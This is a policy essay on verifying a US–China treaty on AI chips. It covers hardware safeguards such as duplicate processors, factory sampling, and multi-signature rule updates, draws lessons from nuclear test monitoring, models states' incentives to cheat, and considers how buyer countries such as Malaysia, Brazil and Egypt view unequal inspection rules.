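But reviewers may miss a subtle weakness in a finished design, or see one that isn't there. In the 1970s the NSA changed parts of DES, an earlier American encryption standard, without saying why, and many people suspected a back door. In 1990 researchers published a new method of attack and found that the changes had made DES more resistant to it. But the NSA had also favoured a short key, which made DES easier to break. An explanation at the time would have helped people see which choice strengthened DES and which weakened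 it.

With *joint design*, engineers from rival countries would start from scratch and agree on each choice. A government that wanted a weak component would have to argue for it in front of its rivals' experts. Joint design would be slow, but it may be necessary for the physical enclosure, because engineers cannot prove mathematically that a box will resist every kind of drill or probe.

*Duplicate processors*, the two-bloc arrangement mentioned earlier, would require the least trust. The device would lock if the two processors disagreed, so one with a hidden flaw could not approve a false report by itself. The blocs would still need to protect the part that compares the outputs, perhaps with one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie give a rise in overhead from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost as an example of a tolerable increase.

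Duplication protects better against false reports than against sabotage. If one bloc hid an instruction in its processor that made it disagree with the other on command, that bloc could lock every device containing the processor, including its rival's. This is close to the remote shutdown China feared in the H20. Each side would therefore still have to examine the other's processor.

A country outside both blocs could trust the device as long as the blocs did not collude. Crypto AG shows the risk of collusion, since two governments owned it together and spied on everyone else. Aarne and Petrie would also let independent security researchers obtain randomly chosen devices and attack them, which would give such countries some protection.

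### Could American and Chinese engineers work together?

Joint work is risky because engineers who learn to protect a chip also learn to attack it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) compares research fields by how far cooperation might spread dangerous capabilities, reveal secrets or create opportunities for harm. It concludes that verification may be one of the more suitable fields for cooperation.

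Some researchers in both countries want to try. On 24 November 2026, Chinese and Western scholars published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and discuss how the two countries could develop methods that both trust. They say the methods differ in maturity and need more testing. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong calls for scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to treat verifiable safety as a shared project. In Washington, IFP recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

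The testing could follow an existing project. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that the startup Lucid Computing is running racks of Nvidia H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack. The attackers control the test plan and publish the results, including failures. A joint version could let Chinese and American engineers attack each other's designs. Each government would be tempted to keep its best attack secret, so a design that survived might still be unsafe.

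### Testing one chip in a thousand

A sound design doesn't help if the factory builds something else. Aarne and Petrie suggest monitoring production with security cameras and staff from each bloc, and having independent laboratories test a random sample of about one in a thousand finished devices.

Suppose a factory secretly alters 1,000 chips and inspectors test each chip with a probability of 1/1000. Any one altered chip escapes testing with a probability of 0.999. All 1,000 escape with a probability of 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37 per cent. The chance of testing at least one is therefore

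1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63 per cent.

Aarne and Petrie's footnote has the correct formula but mislabels it as the chance that inspectors sample none of the altered chips.

| Altered chips | Chance of testing at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 per cent |
| 100 | 9.5 per cent |
| 1,000 | 63 per cent |
| 3,000 | 95 per cent |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9 per cent |

Sampling at this rate would almost certainly expose a plan to train a huge model on altered chips, but it would almost certainly miss a single chip made to steal a model. Inspectors would need to test about one chip in 34 to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a batch of 100 altered chips.

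The table's figures also depend on the test always recognising an altered chip. If it works half the time, the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered chips falls to 39 per cent. Some flaws might show up only when a laboratory images the circuits in detail. Because this is expensive, Aarne and Petrie would allow laboratories to image only some of the sampled chips. If they imaged one in ten, the chance of finding such a flaw in a batch of 1,000 would be less than 10 per cent.

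The older cases suggest where else a supplier might cheat. Sampling would not have exposed Dual_EC_DRBG, because products that contained it matched the published standard. Factory tests would not have caught the NSA opening boxes in transit, so inspectors would have to check seals and retest some chips after delivery. Random allocation would help against Crypto AG's method, because a supplier that could not choose which customer received which device could not save the weak ones for its rivals.

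### Rules that change only when states sign

Governments would also have to decide how much control to give the chips. Under an agreement limited to verification, a governed chip would report what it ran but still run anything its owner wanted. If a state broke the rules or stopped reporting, the others would have to punish it by other means or stop complying themselves.

The alternative is to build the rules into the chip, so that it will not run a forbidden job. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) presents these guarantees, or flexHEGs, as useful where ordinary deterrence fails, including against powerful states that can resist punishment. A government that wanted to leave an agreement enforced this way would have to build new chips without the controls, because its existing chips would still be bound by the rules. That would give the other parties time to react.

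Someone must be able to update those rules as AI changes. In the basic version Aarne and Petrie describe, a chip accepts an update only if every member of a small group of major states has signed it with a secret key. Each update expires after a fixed time, such as three months. If no new version arrives, the chip locks unless a majority or some other share of the group signs an extension.

The signatures are meant to prevent abuses by a majority, such as slowing down the chips that one country uses most or forcing it to share its technology. But they also give each signatory a veto like that of the Security Council's permanent members, so the state least worried about a danger would decide whether the rules covered it.

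The veto would be most harmful after somebody had cheated. Suppose one signatory discovers a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules:

1. It uses the flaw in secret for several months.
2. The other states find out and write an update that closes the gap.
3. Their chips will not accept the update without the cheating state's signature, and it refuses to sign.
4. If the others extend the old version, their chips stay bound by rules that the cheat has escaped. If they let it expire, their chips lock while the cheat's keep running.

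The other states could not even release their own chips from the rules, because that change would also need the cheating state's signature. Under a verification-only agreement, they could respond the same day. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie conclude from a simple model that such an agreement would probably be more stable.

They consider several repairs to the signature system. One is to let a large majority approve updates, but major states would probably demand enough votes to block a decision on their own, which would bring back the veto. Another is to let a single state extend the old version, so that no one can shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign. But a state could then agree to stricter rules in public and secretly keep some data centres on the old ones.

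Under a third fix, chips would fall back on a permanent set of basic permissions when an update expired. Hospitals and businesses could then keep running small or approved jobs during a dispute. This would be hard to build into early versions, and it would still leave honest states unable to train large models while the cheating state carried on.

Aarne and Petrie also discuss operating licences, which a chip would need to renew regularly to keep working. They suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so no single country could switch off another's computers. An accused major state could then license its own chips.

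A treaty could deal with the worst case by giving the inspectorate a signing key of its own. If the inspectorate confirmed that a signatory had tampered with its chips, the inspectorate's signature would replace that state's on updates to everyone else's chips. The other states could then repair or release their chips, though this would not bring the violator's chips back under control. Whoever controlled the inspectorate could misuse the key, so the United States and China would probably fight hard over who ran it.

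## Nuclear test monitoring: what detection is worth when no one can punish

Even if nobody can punish the United States or China for tampering, inspections may be worth having because the warning gives the other side time to protect itself. On this view, the purpose of verification between rivals of similar strength is to provide warning, not to punish the violator. Governments' longest debate about the value of such warning has been over nuclear tests. It began in the 1950s and revived in February 2026, when the United States accused China of having tested in secret.

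### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, an American strategist at the RAND Corporation, thought governments worried too much about catching cheats and too little about what to do next. He argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects to lose more from the consequences than it gains by cheating. In January 1961 he asked in *Foreign Affairs*, "After detection—what?" A government that expected inspectors to catch it might still cheat, he wrote, if it thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

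*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reviews Iklé's own answers. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly, and thought economic sanctions would worry cautious governments more than bold ones. He put more weight on two kinds of military response. *Restorative* measures put the injured state back where it would have been without the treaty, for example by resuming its own tests. They deter poorly, since a cheat gains if it escapes notice and is no worse off than before if it doesn't, which Iklé summarized as "heads you lose, tails we're even". *Punitive* measures use a military build-up to leave the cheat worse off than if it had never signed. They deter better, but the injured state has to pay for the build-up and risk an arms race.

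Forty years later, Roberts found that governments had far more tools for dealing with violations, including specialised treaty bodies and better-targeted sanctions. But he found few cases in which a violator had returned to compliance without regime change. He wrote mainly about Iraq and North Korea, which the major powers could confront together if they chose to.

NIPP's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* examines four cases, including one in which the violator was a superpower. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow it. The Soviet Union denied for years that it had broken the treaty. The United States refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the radar was dismantled, and in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev's government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle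 it. The radar never went into operation. The United States had time to wait because it had found the radar years before it could have been of any use.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit suspicious sites, but they could also use those visits to spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government would accept, and Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that no seismologist had calculated either one.

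The two sides also disagreed on other issues, and they never reached a complete ban. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, the only kind that required on-site inspectors.

Governments agreed on a complete ban in 1996, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it has never entered into force. All 44 states named in an annex must ratify it first, and nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, has built most of the monitoring network anyway, and 307 of 337 planned facilities are working (CTBTO, 2026). The facilities pick up vibrations in the ground, the oceans and the air, and test the air for radioactive material.

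The network can identify explosions as small as about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. It detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, and the Security Council answered each with sanctions. For smaller explosions, the treaty provides on-site inspections, but nobody can request one until the treaty enters into force. The organisation still practises them, and according to Фенин, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an exercise in Namibia in November 2026.

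### The accusation against China

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for others with yields of hundreds of tonnes. This was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating the test ban (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). China has signed the test ban treaty but not ratified it.

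DiNanno said China had hidden the test by "decoupling", setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. In a salt dome, this has reduced an explosion's apparent size by a factor of up to 70. China's known tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock, where the factor would be 20 to 40. A 400-tonne explosion there might therefore look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes, far below what the network can identify.

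The same day, the CTBTO announced that it had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. On 17 February another American official gave the exact time, 9:18 GMT, and a magnitude of about 2.75. The CTBTO then said it had recorded two very small tremors, 12 seconds apart, and could not tell what had caused them. It placed them about 60 kilometres apart, though location estimates are rough for tremors this weak.

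The two statements are consistent, because instruments can record a tremor that is too small to identify. But the first suggested that they had recorded nothing, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published an interview in which its ambassador in Vienna cited that statement as a rebuttal. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) says it is unclear why the organisation took more than ten days to mention the tremors. It adds that nobody has announced finding radioactive traces, which would be direct evidence of a test.

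NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also found a weak signal from the Lop Nur region. Its shape could fit an explosion, but an earthquake can look the same when only one good station records it. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. Inspectors would look for radioactive gases, but these decay within weeks or months, so more data may not settle the matter now. VCDNP (2026) also points out that the test-ban organisation can't take the American claim any further without on-site inspections or a procedure for asking China to explain.

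Nobody appears to have punished China for the alleged test. Governments did respond in other ways:

- President Trump had already said in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with others, which is one of Iklé's restorative measures. China calls the accusation a pretext for this. In August 2026 Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, still described it as a threat.
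- American officials raised the suspected tests in quiet talks with China, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). A Russian summary of the same newspaper report, Govorit Moskva's *WSJ*, adds that China denied them and that the talks covered risk reduction and verification rather than an arms control agreement.
- The two governments discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) cites a report that China suggested the idea first, while Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns*, describe the Trump administration as pushing for it.
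- On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). As Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, explains, the experiment imitated the method China allegedly used.

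Apart from the threat to resume testing, these were attempts to get better information. No one could prove the accusation or punish the accused country, but the accusation still led to talks about visits that no treaty in force required either country to allow. It is too early to say whether the visits will happen.

### Warning time

The United States made its accusation more than five and a half years after the alleged test. The delay was tolerable because one small test changes little. Liang reports that explosions below 100 tonnes help mainly with safety tests and simple low-yield designs, and a country needs years to turn such results into weapons. American bomb designers also have the records of more than 1,000 tests, compared with China's 45.

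A secret AI training run might pay off much sooner. Warning time is the interval between detecting a violation and the moment the violator gains a decisive benefit from it. The injured state has to finish its response within that interval, so warning helps only if:

detection delay + response time < the violator's time to a decisive benefit

Suppose a government starts a forbidden training run on altered chips. The numbers are hypothetical. Training takes 120 days, and testing the model and putting it to military use takes another 60, so the government gains its advantage on day 180. Inspectors visit every 60 days, and a laboratory needs 30 days to confirm that the chips are altered. The government's rival then needs 75 days to strengthen the computer networks it expects the model to attack.

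| Hypothetical days | First case | Slower laboratory | Faster training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest wait for an inspection | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Laboratory confirmation | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Rival's response | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| **Total** | **165** | **195** | **165** |
| Violator's time to a decisive benefit | 180 | 180 | 140 |
| Days to spare | 15 | −15 | −25 |

In the first case the rival is ready with 15 days to spare. If the laboratory takes a month longer, the rival is 15 days late, even though the inspectors caught the cheat. In the last column, better algorithms have cut training from 120 days to 80, so a schedule that was adequate when the two governments signed the treaty no longer is.

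The table uses the longest wait because a cheating country would probably start just after the inspectors left. If it started on a random day, the wait would average only 30 days, but a treaty that relied on that average would fail against a country that timed its cheating carefully.

Monthly inspections would save 30 days, but both governments would have to agree to them. Each government can speed up its own response without the other's agreement, for example by preparing network defences or listing in advance which exports it would withhold. Some preparations would alarm the other side. For example, a government that kept a large cluster of chips ready to start its own forbidden run within a week would also be well placed to cheat first.

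### When cheating pays

Aarne and Petrie put the same idea into a simple model in the second appendix to their report on flexHEGs. Two powers have an agreement, and each can keep it or secretly break it. If one is caught, the other stops complying too and they race. The model has no fines or sanctions, so a power that cheats risks only losing that race or causing a disaster in it.

Aarne and Petrie give each outcome a value:

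| Outcome | Value to a state |
|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 1 |
| It wins the race and avoids catastrophe | U(W) |
| It loses the race | 0 |
| The race ends in catastrophe | 0 |

P(doom) is the chance that a race ends in a catastrophe for both, such as a war or the loss of control over AI. P(W | D) is the chance that the state that cheated first wins, assuming no catastrophe. The first cheat can therefore expect

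U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D).

Keeping the agreement is worth 1, so cheating doesn't pay as long as this product is less than 1. Dividing by the first two terms gives the highest chance of winning at which a state would still comply:

P(W | D) < 1 / [U(W) × (1 − P(doom))].

Aarne and Petrie's example assumes that winning is worth 1.5 times the status quo and that a race carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. A government would then cheat only if it put its chance of winning, P(W | D), above 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74 per cent. If inspectors detect a violation at once, the race starts almost level and P(W | D) stays near 50 per cent, but if they take a year, it may be much higher.

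The other two numbers are guesses. The risk of catastrophe comes from a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent or more. Aarne and Petrie raise it to 10 per cent because an uncontrolled race would presumably be more dangerous. They set the value of winning at 1.5 as a compromise. A government that only wanted to keep what it has would put that value near 1, and one that valued every extra bit of territory and resources equally might put it between 2 and 10.

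That compromise matters a great deal:

| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Highest chance of winning at which a state still complies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 per cent | 74 per cent |
| 1.5 | 5 per cent | 70 per cent |
| 2 | 10 per cent | 56 per cent |
| 2 | 33 per cent | 75 per cent |
| 3 | 10 per cent | 37 per cent |

If winning is worth twice the status quo instead of 1.5 times, the limit falls from 74 to 56 per cent, and even a modest head start would make cheating attractive. If winning is worth three times the status quo, the limit falls below 50 per cent. The agreement would then fail no matter how fast the inspectors worked, because a cheat would accept even odds of winning.

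A high enough risk of catastrophe makes cheating foolish even for a state that is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as P(doom) > 1 / U(W), but the correct threshold from their own condition is P(doom) > 1 − 1 / U(W). If the value of winning, U(W), is 1.5, the threshold is 33 per cent rather than 67, so the mistake makes agreements look less stable than the model implies.

Another assumption, that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe, errs in the opposite direction. As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, most governments would prefer defeat by a rival to human extinction. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0 and the other example values stay the same, the limit drops from 74 to about 68 per cent, because a cheat who fails has less to lose.

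The model also assumes that any detected violation ends the agreement. Real governments might save the agreement after a small violation. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the violator could accept more intrusive inspections for a while, although one secret data centre would make everyone wonder whether there were others.

### Daley's case for reciprocal warning

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, proposes a treaty that would provide warning without limiting AI development. The United States and China would have to declare any training run above a certain amount of computing before it began, and let the other side monitor it. A joint technical body would compare records from the chips with inventories of their locations, and ask for access if the two did not match.

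Daley thinks this could suit both governments under three conditions. Both must expect AI development to continue, neither can expect a short lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the burden of an emergency effort to catch up must outweigh the benefits of secrecy. Each would then give up some secrecy in return for fewer surprises. He does not claim that these conditions hold today.

He also gives three cautions, all drawn from earlier arms control. The first is that information that proves compliance often reveals secrets too. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is so rare, and find evidence for it in the arms competition between the world wars and in Iraq after the Gulf War. *Dual Use Deception* adds that the problem depends on how easily inspectors can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how closely the two are mixed. A missile silo is easy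 to recognise and has no civilian use, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A data centre is as visible as a silo, but like a fermenter it can be used for both civilian and military work.

Daley also cautions that better analysis improves spying. A series of brief reports from a data centre might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. A rival could store the reports and study them years later with more capable AI, so a government has to consider what they might reveal in future as well as today.

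The third is that no one can determine scientifically how much verification is enough. During the Cold War, opponents of a test ban argued that decoupling made the whole ban unverifiable. Decoupling was a real method, but their argument relied on the assumptions most favourable to a cheat about how easy it was to dig the cavity and contain the blast. Opponents of an AI treaty could make the same kind of argument about any imaginable way of hiding a training run.

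Daley worries most that these problems will make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Its rival's politicians then demand more access, and the fear of spying grows. He suggests testing in advance what each monitoring method reveals, and having experts whom both sides trust try to defeat the system before negotiators take fixed positions. The scientists who developed the test-ban network did similar work together, but they took two decades, which would be far too slow for AI.

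### Where warning falls short

A country that is ahead has less reason to want warning, because its rival would use the warning to catch up. Daley accepts this. Aarne and Petrie are more hopeful, and think that even a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning might join an agreement. But under their own example values, racing would be worth more to that leader than the agreement. Multiplying the value of winning (1.5) by the chance of avoiding catastrophe (0.9) and the chance of winning (0.8) gives 1.08, against 1 for the agreement. The leader would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 per cent, or if the country that is behind offered concessions worth more than the 0.08 difference in return for warning. Either condition could be met.

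Ambiguous evidence makes any response harder, because governments that do not want to act can always ask for more proof. Roberts suspects that some American allies found it easier to dispute evidence than to join in penalties. A broken seal in a data centre could be as open to dispute as a magnitude 2.75 tremor. SIPRI observed during the Cold War that technical problems stay solved, while political progress can reverse almost overnight.

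Here detection is more useful as a warning than as grounds for punishment, because a government can protect its own networks on a suspicion that would never justify sanctions. But if it restarted forbidden training on a suspicion that proved false, it would itself end the agreement. A treaty could match responses to the strength of the evidence. A broken seal could lead to a new inspection within days, while only confirmed tampering would release the other side from its limits. Daley similarly recommends graduated consequences, from closer inspection to a suspension of market access.

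The hardest problem is that no inspector could prove that a government had deleted every copy of a forbidden model. The Soviet Union could take down the Krasnoyarsk radar while Americans watched, but a government that had trained a forbidden model could restore its chips to compliance, apologise and still keep a copy on a few disks. The copy would lose value as others trained better models, though it might give its owner a decisive advantage before then.

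If the aim is to stop the model from existing, the deadline in the hypothetical example is therefore day 120, when training ends, rather than day 180. In the first case, inspectors would confirm the tampering on day 90, giving other governments a month to press the violator. With the slower laboratory, they would confirm it on the day training ended, and with faster training, ten days after training ended. Daley calls detection at that point "information, not a warning", and wants chips to report during training and inspectors to be able to challenge a suspicious run quickly. Neither measure would help against a thief who opened a single device and copied a finished model, which could take far less time than any inspection.

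## Whether other states would accept rules that spare their authors

Malaysia packages and tests computer chips but buys its AI processors from abroad. It is also one of the world's fastest-growing sites for data centres. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, written while the American rule of that name was still due to take effect, projected that Malaysian capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027. A chip treaty that left out such countries would give anyone who wanted to cheat an obvious place to hide a training run. But American and Chinese negotiators would probably write most of the treaty, and Malaysia's government has seen how seldom anyone punishes either country for breaking such agreements.

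### What a buyer would be signing

Under the withdrawn Diffusion Framework, companies that wanted the broadest permission had to meet 19 requirements, from vetting staff to disposing of old chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes an international version. Developers would notify a government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and data-centre companies would check the notice before renting out their chips. Only certified developers from participating countries might get large amounts of computing, so a state that stayed out could lose access.

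The same terms would weigh differently on a country that makes chips:

| Term | A state that buys chips | A state that makes them |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Foreigners enter its data centres | The same on paper, but it helps decide which sites are exempt |
| Remote reporting | Its chips run security features designed elsewhere | Its own companies designed them |
| Rule updates | Its chips accept whatever the keyholders sign | It probably holds a key |
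| Penalty for tampering | It may get no new chips or repairs | It can go on making its own |

In return, the buyer would get chips, some warning of what the great powers were training, and perhaps better protection against hidden functions in its hardware. How much it valued the warning would depend on how much it feared dangerous models. The Carnegie Endowment's *Brazil, Argentina, and the Politics of Global Nonproliferation and Nuclear Safeguards* (2016) notes that the spread of nuclear weapons has historically worried advanced nuclear countries most. A government with few data centres may similarly worry less about a dangerous model than about having no models of its own.

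If inspectors caught the United States or China tampering, Malaysia could vote against the violator or stop reporting in protest. But refusing to report would risk Malaysia's own chip supply without hurting the violator. Its best leverage is probably its land and electricity. CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027, and Oracle, an American company, had planned to invest $6.5 billion. Malaysia could refuse new building permits to the violator's companies, though it would lose the investment and they could build elsewhere.

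### Brazil and Egypt refuse stronger inspections

In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while belonging to the NPT. IAEA members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more sites. By the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both the protocol and the basic inspection agreement in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the basic agreement.

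Brazil is one of the 47. In its 2008 defence strategy, quoted in NTI's *Brazil's New Defense Strategy*, it refused to accept any additions to the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Brazil (2015) told a treaty conference that countries which had already given up the nuclear option should not face new obligations on the pretext of non-proliferation. Two conferences later, in May 2026, Brazil (2026) again called the protocol voluntary and tied non-proliferation to disarmament.

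Brazil also has self-interested reasons for refusing the protocol. It enriches uranium with its own technology and is building a nuclear-powered submarine, and the protocol would let inspectors see more of that work. In 2004 it hid its centrifuges from IAEA inspectors behind panels, saying it had to protect industrial secrets. Costa's dissertation on Brazilian and Argentine nuclear diplomacy found that in the 2000s Brazil was pursuing technological autonomy and status, while Argentina wanted export markets. Both refused the protocol, so resentment of the nuclear powers is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

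Brazil and Argentina have lost little by refusing the IAEA's Additional Protocol. They already inspect each other through a joint agency, ABACC, which works alongside the IAEA. Hibbs (2010), in *Nuclear Suppliers Group and the IAEA Additional Protocol*, warned that exempting them from stricter export rules would undermine the protocol as a global standard. The suppliers nevertheless agreed the following year to accept a regional arrangement in place of the protocol.

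Egypt's main grievance is Israel, which has never joined the treaty. Egypt complained in its opening statement to the 2026 conference that nuclear cooperation with countries outside the treaty undermines other countries' confidence that full compliance is worthwhile. A week later, its delegate said that making the protocol compulsory would clearly violate the treaty, according to UN Transcripts' *Main Committee II* (2026). Egypt may also have been wary of what closer inspection would find, since the IAEA reported in 2005 that Egypt had failed to declare some nuclear material and experiments.

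Other countries without nuclear weapons want stronger inspections. At the same meeting, Costa Rica urged everyone to adopt the protocol and asked exporters to insist on the highest standards. The UAE Mission to the UN also supports universal adoption. Brazil and Egypt have stayed in the treaty and still admit inspectors under their basic agreements, but unequal rules seem to have made them unwilling to accept more duties. Such unwillingness would be a serious problem for a chip treaty that had to tighten its rules as AI improved.

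### Three failed conferences

NPT members review the treaty roughly every five years and try to adopt a final document by consensus. They failed in 2015, 2022 and 2026. The treaty's double standard wasn't necessarily the cause, though delegates from countries without nuclear weapons complained about it at length in 2026. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, asked the five nuclear-weapon states to accept full inspections. Arab states objected to governments that "turn a blind eye" when their friends acquire nuclear weapons.

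But the conferences failed because of other disputes. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a plan for a conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. Russia blocked it in 2022 because the text mentioned its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. In 2026 the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons, and Iran rejected it. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement on improving the reviews.

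The 2015 failure is the best evidence that the double standard matters, because Arab states wanted the Middle East conference largely as a way to deal with Israel's weapons. Inequality came up again in 2026, when Iran objected that diplomats had dropped a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear plants. Brazil warned that treating such plants as legitimate targets would gravely weaken the logic of verification. A country asked to give inspectors the address of every large data centre might also fear that those sites would become targets.

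The treaty has survived all three failures. Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) found that members still supported it strongly in their speeches but did little to follow through. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* (2026) was more positive and described genuine commitment from a very large share of members.

### Why weak states join anyway

The NPT has 191 members, by Egypt's count, and bars 186 of them from having nuclear weapons. Many of them did not want to build a bomb and gained from their neighbours' promises not to build one. They also got help with civilian nuclear technology.

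Gibbons, in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, largely credits the United States, which spent decades persuading other governments to join and support the treaty. In a Belfer Center talk, she argued that a country's affinity with American leadership explains whether it accepts further obligations after joining. This fits the Additional Protocol fairly well, since Finland and South Korea promote it and Brazil does not. But the review of her book in *Ethics & International Affairs* says she sometimes underestimates other important actors. It also draws the implication that compliance may fade if American power to reward and coerce does.

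The United States could hardly recruit members for a chip treaty in the same way if those countries suspected it of planning to cheat. China would probably have to recruit members too, and a country that both wanted as a member could bargain for better terms.

Joining also doesn't prove that a state is better off than it would be without the treaty. In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued that powerful states can go ahead without the others, which removes the status quo as an option. Suppose buying chips freely is worth 10 to a country, joining the treaty is worth 7, and staying outside once the treaty exists is worth 4. The country will join, but it ends up 3 worse off than before. Gruber's examples include Mexico, whose position in the American market worsened after Canada signed a free-trade deal with the United States.

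G. John Ikenberry gave a more favorable account in *After Victory* (2001), in which a leading state accepts limits on its own power because weaker states will then cooperate without constant pressure. In return, the weaker states get a say and some protection against abuse. The WTO once offered small countries something like this. Even Antigua could bring a case against the United States and win, though it could not make the United States comply.

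If Gruber is right, buyers of governed chips would join a treaty to keep their supply and start looking for another supplier at once. Ikenberry's argument suggests they would be more loyal if the United States and China accepted real limits. Both could be true of the same country at different times. Near-universal membership would therefore be weak evidence that buyers thought the treaty was fair.

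### What buyers want from AI rules

Some of the first complaints about unequal access to AI chips came from American allies. When the Diffusion Framework put 17 EU members in its middle tier in January 2025, two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said the EU should be able to buy advanced American chips without limits. That April the European Commission set out plans for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. These data centres would give Europe more computing capacity of its own, but most of their chips would still have to come from American designers.

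India has the same problem. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that governance should also ensure access for all, especially in the Global South. His government subsidises computing for Indian researchers and start-ups, but nearly all the processors are foreign. African governments meeting in Kigali that April proposed a $60 billion fund for AI, partly to pay for computing on the continent. These plans would reduce dependence on foreign data centres more than on foreign chips.

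The Gulf states have mostly bargained for access. They made chip deals with Washington, and in April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let foreign governments and companies run data centres there under their own countries' laws. A government willing to make that concession for investment might not object much to inspectors.

Brazil has put more weight on who writes the rules. At the BRICS summit it hosted in July 2025, leaders called for AI governance centred on the United Nations. Egypt, Ethiopia, India, South Africa and the UAE joined Brazil, Russia and China in that statement. Later that month, China's premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. China has an interest in opposing American-led groups, and its proposal did not include access for foreign inspectors to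 Chinese data centres.

The United States has resisted the UN route. In February 2026 the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a summit in New Delhi that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Washington has since opened talks on AI with Beijing, but the buyers are not included. India and the UAE seem to be keeping both options open. They backed the UN in the BRICS statement, then signed the American supply-chain pact in San Francisco in November 2026.

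Britain is trying to bring more countries in. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a promising forum because its members include Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia, the EU and the African Union as well as the United States and China. But it works by consensus and cannot penalise anyone. For a buyer, the compact's value would depend largely on who carried out the independent checks and whether they could enter an American or Chinese data centre.

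### Inspecting the producers

The simplest remedy is to inspect producers as thoroughly as buyers. This should be easier under a chip treaty than under the NPT. If the treaty limited American and Chinese training runs, each government would want inspectors in the other's data centres anyway.

The great powers might prefer to inspect only each other and keep the results private. Countries that buy the chips should therefore ask for an international inspectorate that hires some of its staff from those countries and publishes the same basic facts about every member. Egypt similarly wants the nuclear powers to report regularly on disarmament in a standard, measurable form.

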